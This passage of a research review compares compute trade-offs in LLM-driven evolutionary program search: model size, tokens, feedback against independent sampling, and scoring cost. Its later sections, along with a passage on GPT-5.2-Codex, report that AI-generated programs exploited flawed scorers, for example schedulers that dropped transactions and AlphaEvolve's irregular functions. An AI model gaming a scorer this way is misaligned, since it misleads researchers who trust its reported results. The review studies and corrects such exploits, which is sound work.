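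| Model (parameters) | Proposals per run | Circle packing | Heilbronn triangle | Second autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 1,600 | 78.4 | 24.5 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 1,600 | 93.6 | 56.1 | 96.1 |
| GPT-OSS (20 billion) | 320 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 96.6 |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 160 | 97.6 | 89.8 | 94.3 |

On the autocorrelation task, the smallest model with 1,600 proposals scored slightly higher than the largest with 160. On the Heilbronn task, with the same tenfold advantage in proposals, the smallest model reached only 24.5%, against 89.8% for the largest. Gupta and colleagues also started many differently configured runs and dropped the weak ones, but the best such schedule in their main comparison raised the smallest model only to 36%.

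The 20-billion model beat the 120-billion one on all three tasks with twice as many proposals, so one proposal from the larger model appears to be worth at most about two from the smaller. Their compute per token differs less than their parameter counts suggest, because both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few billion of their parameters for each token. Gupta and colleagues gave the largest model the smaller budget to save money and matched budgets only within each combination of model and task, so the table doesn't show how the models rank at equal cost.

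The best harness also depended on the model. Occasionally rewriting a program other than the best one helped the 3-billion model on circle packing and both GPT-OSS models on the Heilbronn task, but lowered scores elsewhere. An exchange rate measured with one harness may therefore not hold with another. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tanveer in which a redesigned search made up for a smaller model.

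### More thinking per proposal

A search can also use more compute per proposal without changing the model. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) compared OpenEvolve with their own system, Vesper, in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*. OpenEvolve prompts the model for a program and accepts the response as is. Vesper uses a coding agent, which reads the existing files, runs its own drafts and fixes errors before submitting a program. Each condition had 40 million tokens for the 26-circle problem and two runs, and the table gives the better run. The Vesper rows are for its simplest configuration.

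| System and model | Tokens per proposal | Proposals | Cost | Best sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 26,900 | 1,487 | $27 | 2.48092 |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.2 | 23,900 | 1,671 | $107 | 2.41852 |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.2-Codex | 26,500 | 1,510 | $245 | 2.54142 |
| Vesper, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 369,600 | 110 | $42 | 2.63586 |
| Vesper, GPT-5.2-Codex | 89,600 | 452 | $391 | 2.63599 |

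Vesper reached the best known value with 7% to 30% as many proposals as OpenEvolve made with the same model. OpenEvolve never beat the naive grid, and its highest score, 2.54142, equals the grid's to five decimal places. Spending more on OpenEvolve didn't help, since with GPT-5.2 and 146 million tokens, enough to match Vesper's cost of about $390, it generated 4,239 programs and reached only 2.502.

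Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more reasoning per proposal is a better use of tokens than more proposals. Their comparison doesn't isolate reasoning, because a Vesper agent also tests its drafts as it works, so Vesper ran more programs than the 452 it submitted. Within Vesper, the cheaper model used four times as many tokens per proposal as the stronger one and scored slightly lower. Much of the advantage may therefore come from feedback inside each proposal. The result also comes from only one task, and in experiments by Gupta and colleagues the better choice between breadth and depth changed with the model and the problem.

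In the Vesper runs, Ishibashi and colleagues also kept the method fixed and changed the commercial model. GPT-5.2-Codex cost $9.77 per million tokens and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini cost $1.05. At equal tokens, the expensive model scored higher in all four configurations, by 0.00001 to 0.019. They also found it the better value per dollar, since it reached AlphaEvolve's level after about $38. But in two of the four configurations, the cheaper model also finished at that level, for $42. The expensive model needed 3.9 million tokens to get there and the cheaper one at most 40 million, which is up to ten times as many tokens at about a ninth of the price per token. With two runs per configuration, the models are close to tied on the cost of reaching that level.

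The price of GPT-5.2-Codex, the more expensive model, doesn't account for programs that exploit the scorer. In the two configurations where a second agent checked for such exploits, it flagged about 8% and 17% of GPT-5.2-Codex's programs and none of the cheaper model's.

*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests reasoning more directly, although its agents design learning algorithms in ordinary sessions instead of evolving programs. Raising only the reasoning-effort setting from lowest to highest increased the median cost per task about twentyfold, from $1.69 to $34.60, and roughly doubled the score. At low effort, agents mostly adjusted budgets and optimiser settings. The share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm itself rose from 8% at the lowest effort to 64% at the highest. The paper attributes most of the gain to agents attempting this harder kind of change more often, and much less to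 better attempts. Even at the highest effort, the score was only about a tenth of the way from the supplied algorithm to the optimum.

### Mixing strong and weak models

A search can use more than one model. Novikov and colleagues use Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas quickly and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones that may lead to a breakthrough. Georgiev and colleagues found that some runs using only high-end models did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one. They attribute this to the variety of approaches a different model adds, even when its ideas are worse on average. They don't report how often this happened or how large the difference was.

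A simple calculation makes the explanation plausible. Suppose the scores of a strong model's proposals are normally distributed with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.1, and those of a weak model's proposals with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.2. The best of 100 proposals then scores about 1.25 for the strong model and 1.30 for the weak one. The weak model's best score is higher only because its scores vary more.

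The difference in price is a second reason to mix the models. A budget for 100 calls to the expensive model in the autocorrelation experiment would also pay for 90 expensive calls and 150 to 300 cheap ones. At that problem's exchange rate of two cheap calls to one expensive call, the mixture would be worth 165 to 240 expensive calls. On a problem that the cheap model can't solve, the mixture loses only ten expensive calls. It is therefore a reasonable hedge for someone who doesn't know the exchange rate in advance.

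### When more samples can replace a better model

The exchange rate probably depends on how the scorer rewards partial progress. Suppose a discovery needs several improvements, and the weak model is half as likely as the strong one to make each of them. If every improvement raises the score, the search can keep it, and the weak model needs twice as many proposals no matter how many improvements there are. If the score rises only when all of them are in place, the disadvantage multiplies:

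| Improvements needed at once | Proposals the weak model needs, relative to the strong one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times |
| 3 | 8 times |
| 5 | 32 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times |

If the stronger model costs 15 to 30 times as much, the weak model stops being cheaper once progress requires four or five simultaneous improvements. This would explain why the weak model was so much cheaper to use on autocorrelation, where the score reflects small gains, and why the ratio grows on harder problems. It assumes that the weak model can make each improvement at all, since more samples won't help if it never writes one of them.

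On circle packing, more samples can make up for a smaller model, provided the model is above a certain level. ThetaEvolve reached the best known value with a model of 8 billion parameters and up to 204,800 programs per run. In experiments by Xing and colleagues, a single model of that size came close with 512 calls. On the Heilbronn task, more samples did not make up for the weakness of models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, at least within 1,600 proposals per run. The prompt can also change whether a weaker model is enough. Xing and colleagues point out that ShinkaEvolve's prompt for circle packing explicitly suggests a numerical optimiser, so a weaker model does not have to think of using one, which is the hardest step for it.

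People can't easily tell whether a weak model has a tiny chance of solving a new problem or no chance, because either could produce a run of failures. Xing and colleagues leave a test for this that takes little compute to future work.

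## Evolution against independent sampling at equal cost

A search that shows the model its earlier programs needs longer prompts than independent sampling, which uses only the task description. The same compute budget therefore allows more independent samples, and feedback helps only if it improves the proposals enough to make up for their smaller number. In theory, selection outperforms independent sampling by orders of magnitude when an answer takes several steps that each raise the score, but gains little when the model can write the whole answer in one reply. Experiments have found examples of both outcomes.

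### AlphaEvolve with the feedback removed

Novikov and colleagues tested a "no evolution" version of AlphaEvolve that gives the model the same starting program in every prompt, so it never sees earlier improvements. The full system did better on both matrix multiplication and the kissing problem, but they show the difference only as curves on an aggregated scale and don't state its size.

As with the small-model version, the budget axis has no unit. If both versions made the same number of calls, the one without feedback probably used less compute, because AlphaEvolve's normal prompts include several earlier programs. The ablation would then compare the two at an equal number of proposals, which favours evolution.

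On many of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve passes on the best construction found so far as well as code. Each new search procedure has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve that construction. Early procedures tend to make large gains from crude starting points, and later ones fine-tune. After 100 procedures of 1,000 seconds each, a construction has had about 28 hours of search, while an independent sample has only its own time limit. The white paper doesn't say whether the "no evolution" version also passed constructions on. If it didn't, part of the measured benefit comes from the longer search on a single construction, and the rest comes from feedback to the language model.

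### Nine problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues made this comparison on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, measuring cost in dollars. They wrote two simple baselines that use Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first is independent sampling. The second, which they call sequential conditioned sampling, generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran successfully, and puts them and their scores into the prompt for the next 20. It starts afresh after ten batches. The method has feedback but almost no selection, because any program that runs without errors can be reused.

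The evolutionary method was ShinkaEvolve, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash Lite to make 500 to 800 generations for the same $20. One of the three researchers works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and the team adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because the defaults were not competitive. All methods used the same prompts, which contained minimal domain knowledge. The AlphaEvolve column is only for reference because Google DeepMind has not published AlphaEvolve's budgets.

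| Problem (arrow shows the better direction) | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square ↑ | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Distance ratio of 16 points ↓ | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions ↑ | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
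| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four. A difference of less than about one part in 100,000 counted as a match.

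Comparing the two baselines isolates the effect of showing the model earlier programs. Sequential sampling won on four problems, lost on two and tied on three. The largest relative gain was about 9%, on the Heilbronn triangles. Every method reached the same value on the uncertainty inequality, a problem from Fourier analysis, because its formulation leaves only three numbers to choose. Any competent optimiser finds the best ones, so no search method can do better without changing the formulation.

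Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because a full comparison cost more than $70 each time, so luck may have decided some of the close results. The baselines improved slightly with more spending. When the comparison included programs generated beyond the $20 limit, sequential sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's circle packing result, and independent sampling improved from 1.535 to 1.529 on the first autocorrelation inequality.

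The baselines also finished sooner, taking 1 to 3 hours per problem against about 10 for ShinkaEvolve, because many processor cores can run independent programs at once. With a budget of only 50 programs per contest, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contests. That budget limits how long a chain of improvements can get, and Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's strictly sequential search can commit too early to a poor approach.

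*ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) repeated the comparison on the same nine problems and two others, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 200 programs per run and three runs per setting. Sequential sampling had a better average than ShinkaEvolve on all 11 problems with ten batches of 20 programs, and on nine of the 11 with 20 batches of 10. This agrees with the earlier result and is based on more runs, but both methods had the same number of programs rather than the same cost.

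Their own system, ExpEvolve, extends sequential sampling by asking a language model which ideas separate good programs from bad ones, then requesting new programs with or without those ideas. Its average was at least as good as sequential sampling's on every problem in both arrangements. Feedback therefore seems to help more when a model extracts lessons from it. However, the 200-program budget doesn't count the extra model calls that label programs and propose ideas, so the size of the advantage at equal cost is unknown.

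### The kissing number in 11 dimensions

Both simple baselines did far worse than AlphaEvolve on one problem, arranging 438 spheres around a central one where AlphaEvolve arranged 593. ShinkaEvolve arranged 402. Gideoni and colleagues introduced sequential sampling with problems like this in mind. They observed that language models often list the sphere positions directly and, at least in a first answer, don't extend known constructions. Both baselines reached exactly 438, so they may well have reproduced the same known arrangement.

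The difference of 155 spheres may not come from evolution alone, although Novikov and colleagues found that removing evolution worsened results on this problem. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and probably much larger than $20, and its prompts probably contained more domain knowledge. It can also use hours of computation to score one proposal, while the baselines had five minutes.

Later results show that the baseline's figure is unstable. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, sequential sampling reached 582 in all three runs with ten batches of 20 programs. With 20 batches of 10, also 200 programs in total, the average fell to 413 and the best run reached 438. ShinkaEvolve averaged 462, and its best run reached 566. Changing the batch size moved the average by more than the difference between 438 and 593. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also newer than Gemini 2.5 and may have learned better arrangements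 from its training data. Even so, 582 is 11 short of AlphaEvolve's result and 10 short of the previous record, so no simple method in these experiments has made a new discovery on this problem.

### Counting tokens instead of proposals

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured how many tokens feedback uses. They reused the design of their earlier study of long runs and many runs, with 600 runs of the same three methods on the same five tasks, again using GPT-5 mini. This time they also added up the tokens used to produce each program. As a control, they generated 8,000 independent programs per task from the task description alone.

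One evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and task, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Most of the difference comes from the prompt, which contains the program being edited and part of the archive, both of which grow during a run. Retries and calls that steer the search also bring the average to 1.3 to 1.8 model calls per proposal. On one task, AdaEvolve used 1.9 times as many tokens as another method for the same number of proposals.

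Comparing the two at equal numbers of proposals therefore gives evolution about six times the compute of independent sampling, while comparing them at equal tokens gives sampling about six times as many tries. The table shows how much higher evolution's best score was under each rule, with ranges covering the three methods. The team first removed programs that exploited flaws in the scorers, one of which had made evolution look five times better than sampling on transaction scheduling.

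| Task | Tokens per proposal ÷ tokens per sample | Evolution's lead at equal proposals | Evolution's lead at equal tokens | Gain from the last doubling of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 6.0 | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% | 1.37% |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% | 3.63% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% | 0.00% |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% | 0.44% |
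| PRISM | 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0.38% |

At equal tokens, evolution and sampling were within 5% of each other in 12 of the 15 method-task pairs, with sampling slightly ahead in one. The other three are all on the Heilbronn task. Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artefact of the accounting. Their figures support a weaker claim, because 11 of the 15 pairs were already within 5% at equal proposals, and counting tokens instead of proposals lowered evolution's average lead only from 8.5% to 6.9%. The margins are small mainly because the tasks leave little room for improvement and the team removed the exploits.

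A small percentage lead can also mean a large difference in discoveries, and evolution's lead on circle packing was decisive for anyone hoping to beat a record. In the team's other study, EvoX's best packing reached 2.636. If it scored about the same in this comparison, a 4% lead puts the best independent sample at roughly 2.53, about the level of the naive grid. Sampling had also stopped improving, since doubling the number of samples added nothing.

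Sampling was nearly flat on most tasks while the evolutionary curves were still rising, so Oved and colleagues treat evolution's margins as lower bounds. The sampling pool covers only 28 to 48 million tokens, about a fifth of what each group of 40 evolutionary runs used. The argument is strong for the Heilbronn task, where sampling gained 1.37% per doubling and would need about 16 more doublings, or 65,000 times as many samples, to close the gap even if that gain didn't shrink. The argument is weaker for Cloudcast, where the last doubling of samples gained 3.63%, almost as much as evolution's largest lead. The comparison also favours evolution slightly, because Oved and colleagues pick the best number of runs for each budget after seeing the results.

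Tokens are a better unit than proposals, but they don't measure cost. Model providers usually charge several times as much for output tokens as for prompt tokens, and much of an evolutionary proposal is prompt. Suppose a proposal has 23,000 prompt tokens and 4,000 output tokens, and an independent sample has 1,000 and 4,000. The proposal uses 5.4 times as many tokens, but if output tokens cost five times as much as prompt tokens, it costs only about twice as much. Discounts for cached prompts could reduce the cost ratio further. A comparison in dollars would then fall between the two middle columns of the table.

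The team repeated part of the experiment with other models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution led at equal tokens by 1% to 7% on circle packing and 17% to 26% on the Heilbronn task, similar to the earlier results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three systems tasks, it led by 53% to 59% on Cloudcast, 15% to 25% on transaction scheduling and 6% to 15% on PRISM. The average lead across those nine pairs was 30%, compared with about 2% for the same pairs with GPT-5 mini, so changing the model mattered far more than changing the unit.

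### Selection without the machinery

Evolutionary systems combine feedback with archives, islands and selection rules that manage it. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) keeps only the feedback. In each round, the model proposes 64 or 512 edits to the best program so far, and the best new program replaces the old one if its score is at least as high. Hill Sampling differs from the plain search that Xing and colleagues used to study depth and breadth only in that it also accepts ties.

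The three Oracle researchers compared evolutionary search with repeated sampling, which always edits the original program. They gave both methods the same number of completions. This comparison is fairer here than for systems with archives, because each prompt contains a single program under either method. The completions may still differ in length, since an improved program can be longer than the original.

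The results varied by task, with three runs per method on each:

- On circle packing with GPT-OSS-20B, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top scores.
- On Erdős's minimum overlap problem with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, repeated sampling had a high average, but none of its runs matched the best of Hill Sampling.
- On sums and differences of sets with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, all methods did about equally well and stopped at around 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. Beck and colleagues suspect a weakness in the model or in the information they gave it, including a starting program that searched only small integers.

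With longer time limits for each program, Hill Sampling packed the 26 circles with a sum of radii of 2.635983085. This took 14 rounds of 512 completions, or 7,168 in total, and about four and a half hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The sum is less than one hundred-millionth larger than that of ThetaEvolve, which had up to 204,800 programs per run. A difference this small can depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge, so the result is best read as a tie. On the Erdős problem, Hill Sampling reached a bound of 0.380898 after 70 rounds, or 35,840 completions, beating AlphaEvolve's 0.380923.

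Beck and colleagues then tried to improve the method on the Erdős problem. They kept several top programs instead of one, added random or deliberately different programs, ran separate subpopulations, showed the model the output of its code, and trained the model during the search. None of these changes gave a significant advantage, and most lowered the score. They tested the changes only on this problem, which needed the fewest rounds of improvement and so gave an archive of programs the least time to help.

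Gupta and colleagues studied the same question at a much larger scale, using 3.1 million model responses. Their baseline is nearly identical to Hill Sampling. They rebuilt OpenEvolve and another system, TTT-Discover, one component at a time, and tested the resulting 30 designs on 12 combinations of model and problem.

For each combination, a design's best score in five runs was compared with the best of five baseline runs, drawn repeatedly from a larger pool. To count as better in general, a design had to beat the baseline significantly on at least 7 of the 12 combinations. No design met this standard, and versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler designs. Keeping a larger set of top programs gave no significant gain, and a tree search that balances good programs against rarely tried ones helped mainly on the Heilbronn task.

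Some individual wins may be due to chance, because testing 30 designs on 12 combinations makes about 360 comparisons, of which about 18 would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. Five runs per design are too few to detect a modest improvement reliably. The study has no independent-sampling arm, so it shows only that elaborate feedback rarely beats simple feedback.

Beck and colleagues' evidence for the simple step comes from few runs, but it fits Xing and colleagues' results. In their experiments, a single round of 512 proposals did far worse than many rounds on the Heilbronn task and about as well as the best split on the 16-point distance ratio task.

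### Which tasks reward feedback

Feedback helped on the Heilbronn task in every one of these comparisons, with open models of 8 billion parameters, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Heilbronn and circle packing differ in how programs reach a good score. In the runs that Xing and colleagues examined, circle packing improved mostly in one jump, when a program first used a numerical optimiser, so feedback adds little if a model writes such a program in its first reply. Good Heilbronn programs kept improving for hundreds of rounds. The number of unknowns doesn't explain why feedback helped on Heilbronn, because placing 11 points takes 22 numbers, far fewer than the 78 of a circle packing.

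Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this account. With independent sampling alone, it found a circle packing with a sum of radii of 2.632 for $20, while GPT-5 mini's samples seem to have stalled near the naive grid. Feedback can therefore help one model on a task and hardly help another, and some tasks that benefit from it now may hardly benefit as models improve. The gap between GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on Cloudcast may have the same cause, although Oved and colleagues don't test this.

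Another possible explanation is that feedback helps only by keeping the code working, since an evolutionary search starts each edit from a program that already runs. Only 1,612 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 8,000 independent Heilbronn attempts produced a valid program, compared with 5,988 on circle packing. But making every attempt valid would increase the number of valid programs only fivefold, or a little over two doublings. If each doubling adds about 1.4%, as it did with GPT-5 mini, the gain would be about 3%, a small part of the 17% to 26% lead.

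Working code matters more in machine-learning competitions, where first attempts almost never run without errors. Gideoni and colleagues therefore had to add a step in which the model repairs its own program until it runs. With 24 hours and one graphics processor per competition for each method, independent sampling still matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions, on only two of ten competitions, while sequential sampling did so on six.

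A practical example of steady improvement comes from mobile networks. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write programs that divide a cell's radio capacity among services. The prompt for each edit included the parent's source code and a summary of how it had performed, such as how often each service met its target. On test data that the search had not used, they measured how far each program got from a baseline rule, at 0%, to a reference that knows the true state of the radio channel, at 100%:

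| Method | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Independent prompting | 16.3% |
| Evolution from scratch | 32.1% |
| Evolution from a supplied starting program | 51.0% |

All three methods made the same number of proposals, so prompting probably used fewer tokens, and extra samples might have narrowed the gap. The supplied starting program added about 19 percentage points, slightly more than the 16 that evolution added to prompting.

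Oved and colleagues advise checking whether search helps on a task before choosing a search method. This can be done with little compute by drawing a few hundred independent samples and then using the same number of tokens on edits to the best one. If the samples have stopped improving but the edits have not, a longer search is likely to help. If neither improves, a better model, prompt or problem statement is more likely to help.

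## Compute spent on scoring programs, and errors in the scorer

Token counts leave out the compute spent on scoring, which every proposal requires, whether it is an edit or an independent sample. Scoring adds little on circle packing, but on other tasks it accounts for most of the cost or most of the waiting time. Scorers also have flaws, and a search that makes more proposals is more likely to find one.

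### Search mode

A language model is a slow way to try out mathematical objects. To find a 50-vertex graph with as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four, an ordinary local search adds or removes one edge at a time and keeps the changes that help. Each step takes almost no compute, while a model call takes vastly more. Georgiev and colleagues note that program search therefore often examines thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. It can still do better when the best objects have short descriptions as code, but brute force is hard to beat when they don't and the score is quick to compute.

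Search mode brings back brute-force search because each proposal is a search procedure with its own time limit. If one trial takes a tenth of a millisecond, a procedure with a 100-second limit tries a million objects, so 1,000 model calls lead to a billion trials.

Search mode grew out of a failure on the first problem the team attempted. The model then suggested one mathematical function per call, so the number of calls limited the search. To get more from each call, the team had the scorer also evaluate thousands of simple transformations of the suggested function, which used more compute. The results were poor, partly because the system had to use a fixed, hand-written search method. In search mode, the model also writes the search method.

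Raising the time limit can bring the same diminishing returns as raising the number of proposals, for example when a procedure keeps restarting from random positions. Doubling the limit also doubles the processor time of the whole run, including the time spent on hopeless procedures. Starting each procedure from the best construction found so far, as AlphaEvolve often does, avoids some of this waste.

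### Dropping weak programs early

Testing proposals in stages saves processor time because most of them are bad. If a short first test, or screen, takes 5% as much processor time as the full test and 20% of proposals pass it, the average proposal takes 25% as much time as a full test.

How much compute screening saves depends on how much the screen itself uses. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve to write rules for what a language model should drop from its working memory. In a run of 1,500 iterations, about 12% of proposals survived the staged tests, and the paper estimates an eightfold saving in compute over testing every proposal in full. The saving would be about 8.3-fold (1/0.12) if the early stages used no compute, so they must have used almost none.

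Gideoni and colleagues estimate that a scheme that retests the top 20% of candidates would only halve the compute spent on scoring, because its first stage also uses a lot of compute. For example, running three repeats for every candidate and ten more for the top fifth averages five per candidate, half as many as running ten for every candidate.

*Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) evolves programs that form parts of an optimiser that repeatedly breaks and repairs a solution. It screens each program with 500 steps on small problems, and runs it for 1,000 steps on the full benchmark only if its result ranks in the top 20% of everything scored so far in the run. This standard probably gets easier to meet over time because later programs are ranked against the weak early ones, so more than a fifth may pass late in a run.

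A screen can also reject good programs. If the screen behind the fourfold saving above rejected 30% of the real improvements, the search would need about 1.4 times as many proposals, and so 1.4 times as many model calls. The staged test would then save compute overall only if a full test used more than about two-thirds as much compute as a model call. Testing a circle packing uses less than that, but testing a program that trains a neural network almost certainly uses more.

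### When scoring sets the pace

AlphaEvolve's longest tests use around 100 compute-hours. Novikov and colleagues warn that unless these tests run in parallel, new generations appear more slowly and the search can make fewer successive improvements.

For example, a search might have 20 proposals per round. The model writes them all in parallel in one minute, and the next round starts when the scorer finishes.

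| Scoring per proposal | Cores | Time per round | Time for 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1 | 2 minutes | 17 hours |
| 100 seconds | 1 | 34 minutes | 12 days |
| 100 seconds | 20 | 2.7 minutes | 22 hours |
| 1,000 seconds | 20 | 18 minutes | 6 days |
| 100 core-hours, in 100 equal parts | 2,000 | 61 minutes | 21 days |

In the first row, the model and the scorer take equal time, and in all the others scoring takes longer. Twenty cores shorten the 100-second case from 34 minutes to under 3, but a twenty-first would not help, because each procedure runs for its full 100-second limit. Beyond that point, extra cores help only if the scoring of a single proposal can be split into independent parts, such as runs from different random starting points.

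Scoring can be the slower part of a search and still cost less than the model. The 500 rounds contain 10,000 proposals, which would cost $250 to $400 to generate at the 25 to 40 proposals per dollar that Gideoni and colleagues got from ShinkaEvolve. Scoring each proposal for 1,000 seconds at four cents per core-hour adds about $110, so in that case scoring limits the speed but the model accounts for most of the cost. At 100 core-hours per proposal, scoring costs $40,000 and is both the slower step and the larger expense.

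Circle packing programs are among the faster ones to score. With Gemini 3 Flash, Yang and colleagues measured 2.9 seconds of scoring and 7.8 seconds of elapsed time per program for TurboEvolve, and 6.0 and 29.9 seconds for OpenEvolve. Most of the elapsed time therefore went to something other than scoring, presumably model calls. A geometric problem that Georgiev and colleagues ran in search mode was much slower. AlphaEvolve had to overlap thin triangles so that they covered as little area as possible, and it beat a known construction within 5 to 10 evolution steps, which took one to two hours, or about 12 minutes per step.

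Novikov and colleagues report that the changes behind their faster matrix multiplication algorithms took 15 mutations. If each mutation took 100 core-hours to score and every one succeeded at the first attempt, a chain of 15 would take two months on one core, or 15 hours spread over 100 cores.

Like FunSearch, AlphaEvolve starts new turns before earlier ones finish, rather than working in rounds. A proposal written while 19 others are still being scored can't build on any of them, so slow scoring acts like extra breadth even without rounds.

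### Scorer exploits

A scorer exploit is a program that gets a high score through a flaw in the scorer without solving the task. Exploits may be rare among proposals, but a search keeps its highest-scoring program, and an exploit often scores higher than any program that solves the task can. If one run in 20 finds an exploit, the chance that a study reports one as its best result is 5% with one run, 14% with three runs, and 87% with 40 runs.

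The 40-run experiments in *Evolution or Illusion?* had a scorer error on the transaction scheduling task. The task has three workloads of 100 transactions each. The scorer checked that no transaction appeared twice but not that all 100 were present. Two of the 40 AdaEvolve runs ended with a program that scheduled only one transaction per workload.

| Strategy | Best score of 40 runs | Transactions scheduled |
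|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 255 of 300 |
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's score was more than four times any earlier result, but its program exploited a flaw in the scorer. OpenEvolve's best program exploited the same flaw less conspicuously by dropping about 45 transactions from one workload. The lowest-scoring strategy was the only one whose best program processed every transaction.

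The exploit also distorted the averages. AdaEvolve had the highest expected score for a single run, 4,766 against 4,255 for EvoX. If both exploiting runs scored 21,277, its other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last. With 40 runs per strategy, an exploit like this could produce the wrong winner on either measure, though a study with one run per strategy would probably have missed it.

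The paper kept the exploits in its tables to keep its scores comparable with earlier work. In a later comparison by tokens, Oved and colleagues re-ran the best programs and counted only those that placed every transaction. AdaEvolve's lead over independent sampling at equal tokens fell from 5.06 times to 1.02 times. OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02, and EvoX's stayed at 1.04. Counting tokens instead of proposals had not revealed the problem, because the search found the exploit early and with few tokens.

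Selection then spread the exploit. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates scored at its level. Once such a program has the highest score, it becomes a parent in later prompts, and the run uses its remaining budget on variations of a program that does almost nothing.

Oved and colleagues looked for similar flaws in all five of their tasks. The table counts the runs whose own best program failed a direct check:

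| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with missing transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that deliver no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that understate their own price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | Servers that answer 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No invalid solutions | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle | No invalid solutions | 0 of 120 |

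The two geometry tasks had no scoring errors because their scorers check the whole solution. The PRISM programs did not affect the published comparison because the team already required a minimum success rate in that comparison. Without that requirement, the highest-scoring program from many runs of each of the three strategies would have been a broken server.

Exploits also vary with the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-5 mini, all 118 of the best transaction schedulers that the team checked were complete, but three Cloudcast programs still understated their price. A scorer may therefore fail when the model changes, even if it worked before.

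Mathematical scorers can be exploited. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the problem setup instead of genuine solutions, usually because the scorer checked a condition only approximately, for example by testing whether a function is positive at a finite number of points. On the first problem they attempted, AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and the scorer estimated its integrals numerically. The search always ended up with a highly irregular function whose integrals the scorer misestimated, giving it an impossibly high score. Such a score is easy to notice, but an exploit that beat the record by 0.1% would look like a discovery.

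### Lucky scores

Even a flawless scorer can mislead a search if its scores are noisy. Gideoni and colleagues studied this in automatic agent design, on the competition maths task that ShinkaEvolve had used with a small language model. Scoring a design typically costs $1 to $10, far more than writing it, so the number of designs scored is the budget that matters. They compared independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, an earlier system for designing agents, scoring roughly 50 to 90 designs per method.

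The searches scored each design three times on the questions of a 2024 competition. On the 2025 questions, the accuracy of the winning designs dropped by more than 10%. The accuracy of a simple majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer, dropped by only about 5%, perhaps because the newer questions are harder. The vote was then more accurate than every design the searches had picked. When the team scored the designs ten times instead of three, the searched designs also did worse on the original 2024 questions, and the probability that ShinkaEvolve's design beat the one from independent sampling was 0.49.

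Noise in the scores explains much of the extra drop that the searched designs suffered. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing a score's standard deviation to half a percentage point would take more than 60 repeats of the 2025 questions, at over 20 times the usual cost. That implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points for a score from three repeats. Among 50 equally good designs, the highest score would then be 5 points too high on average, which is close to the extra drop.

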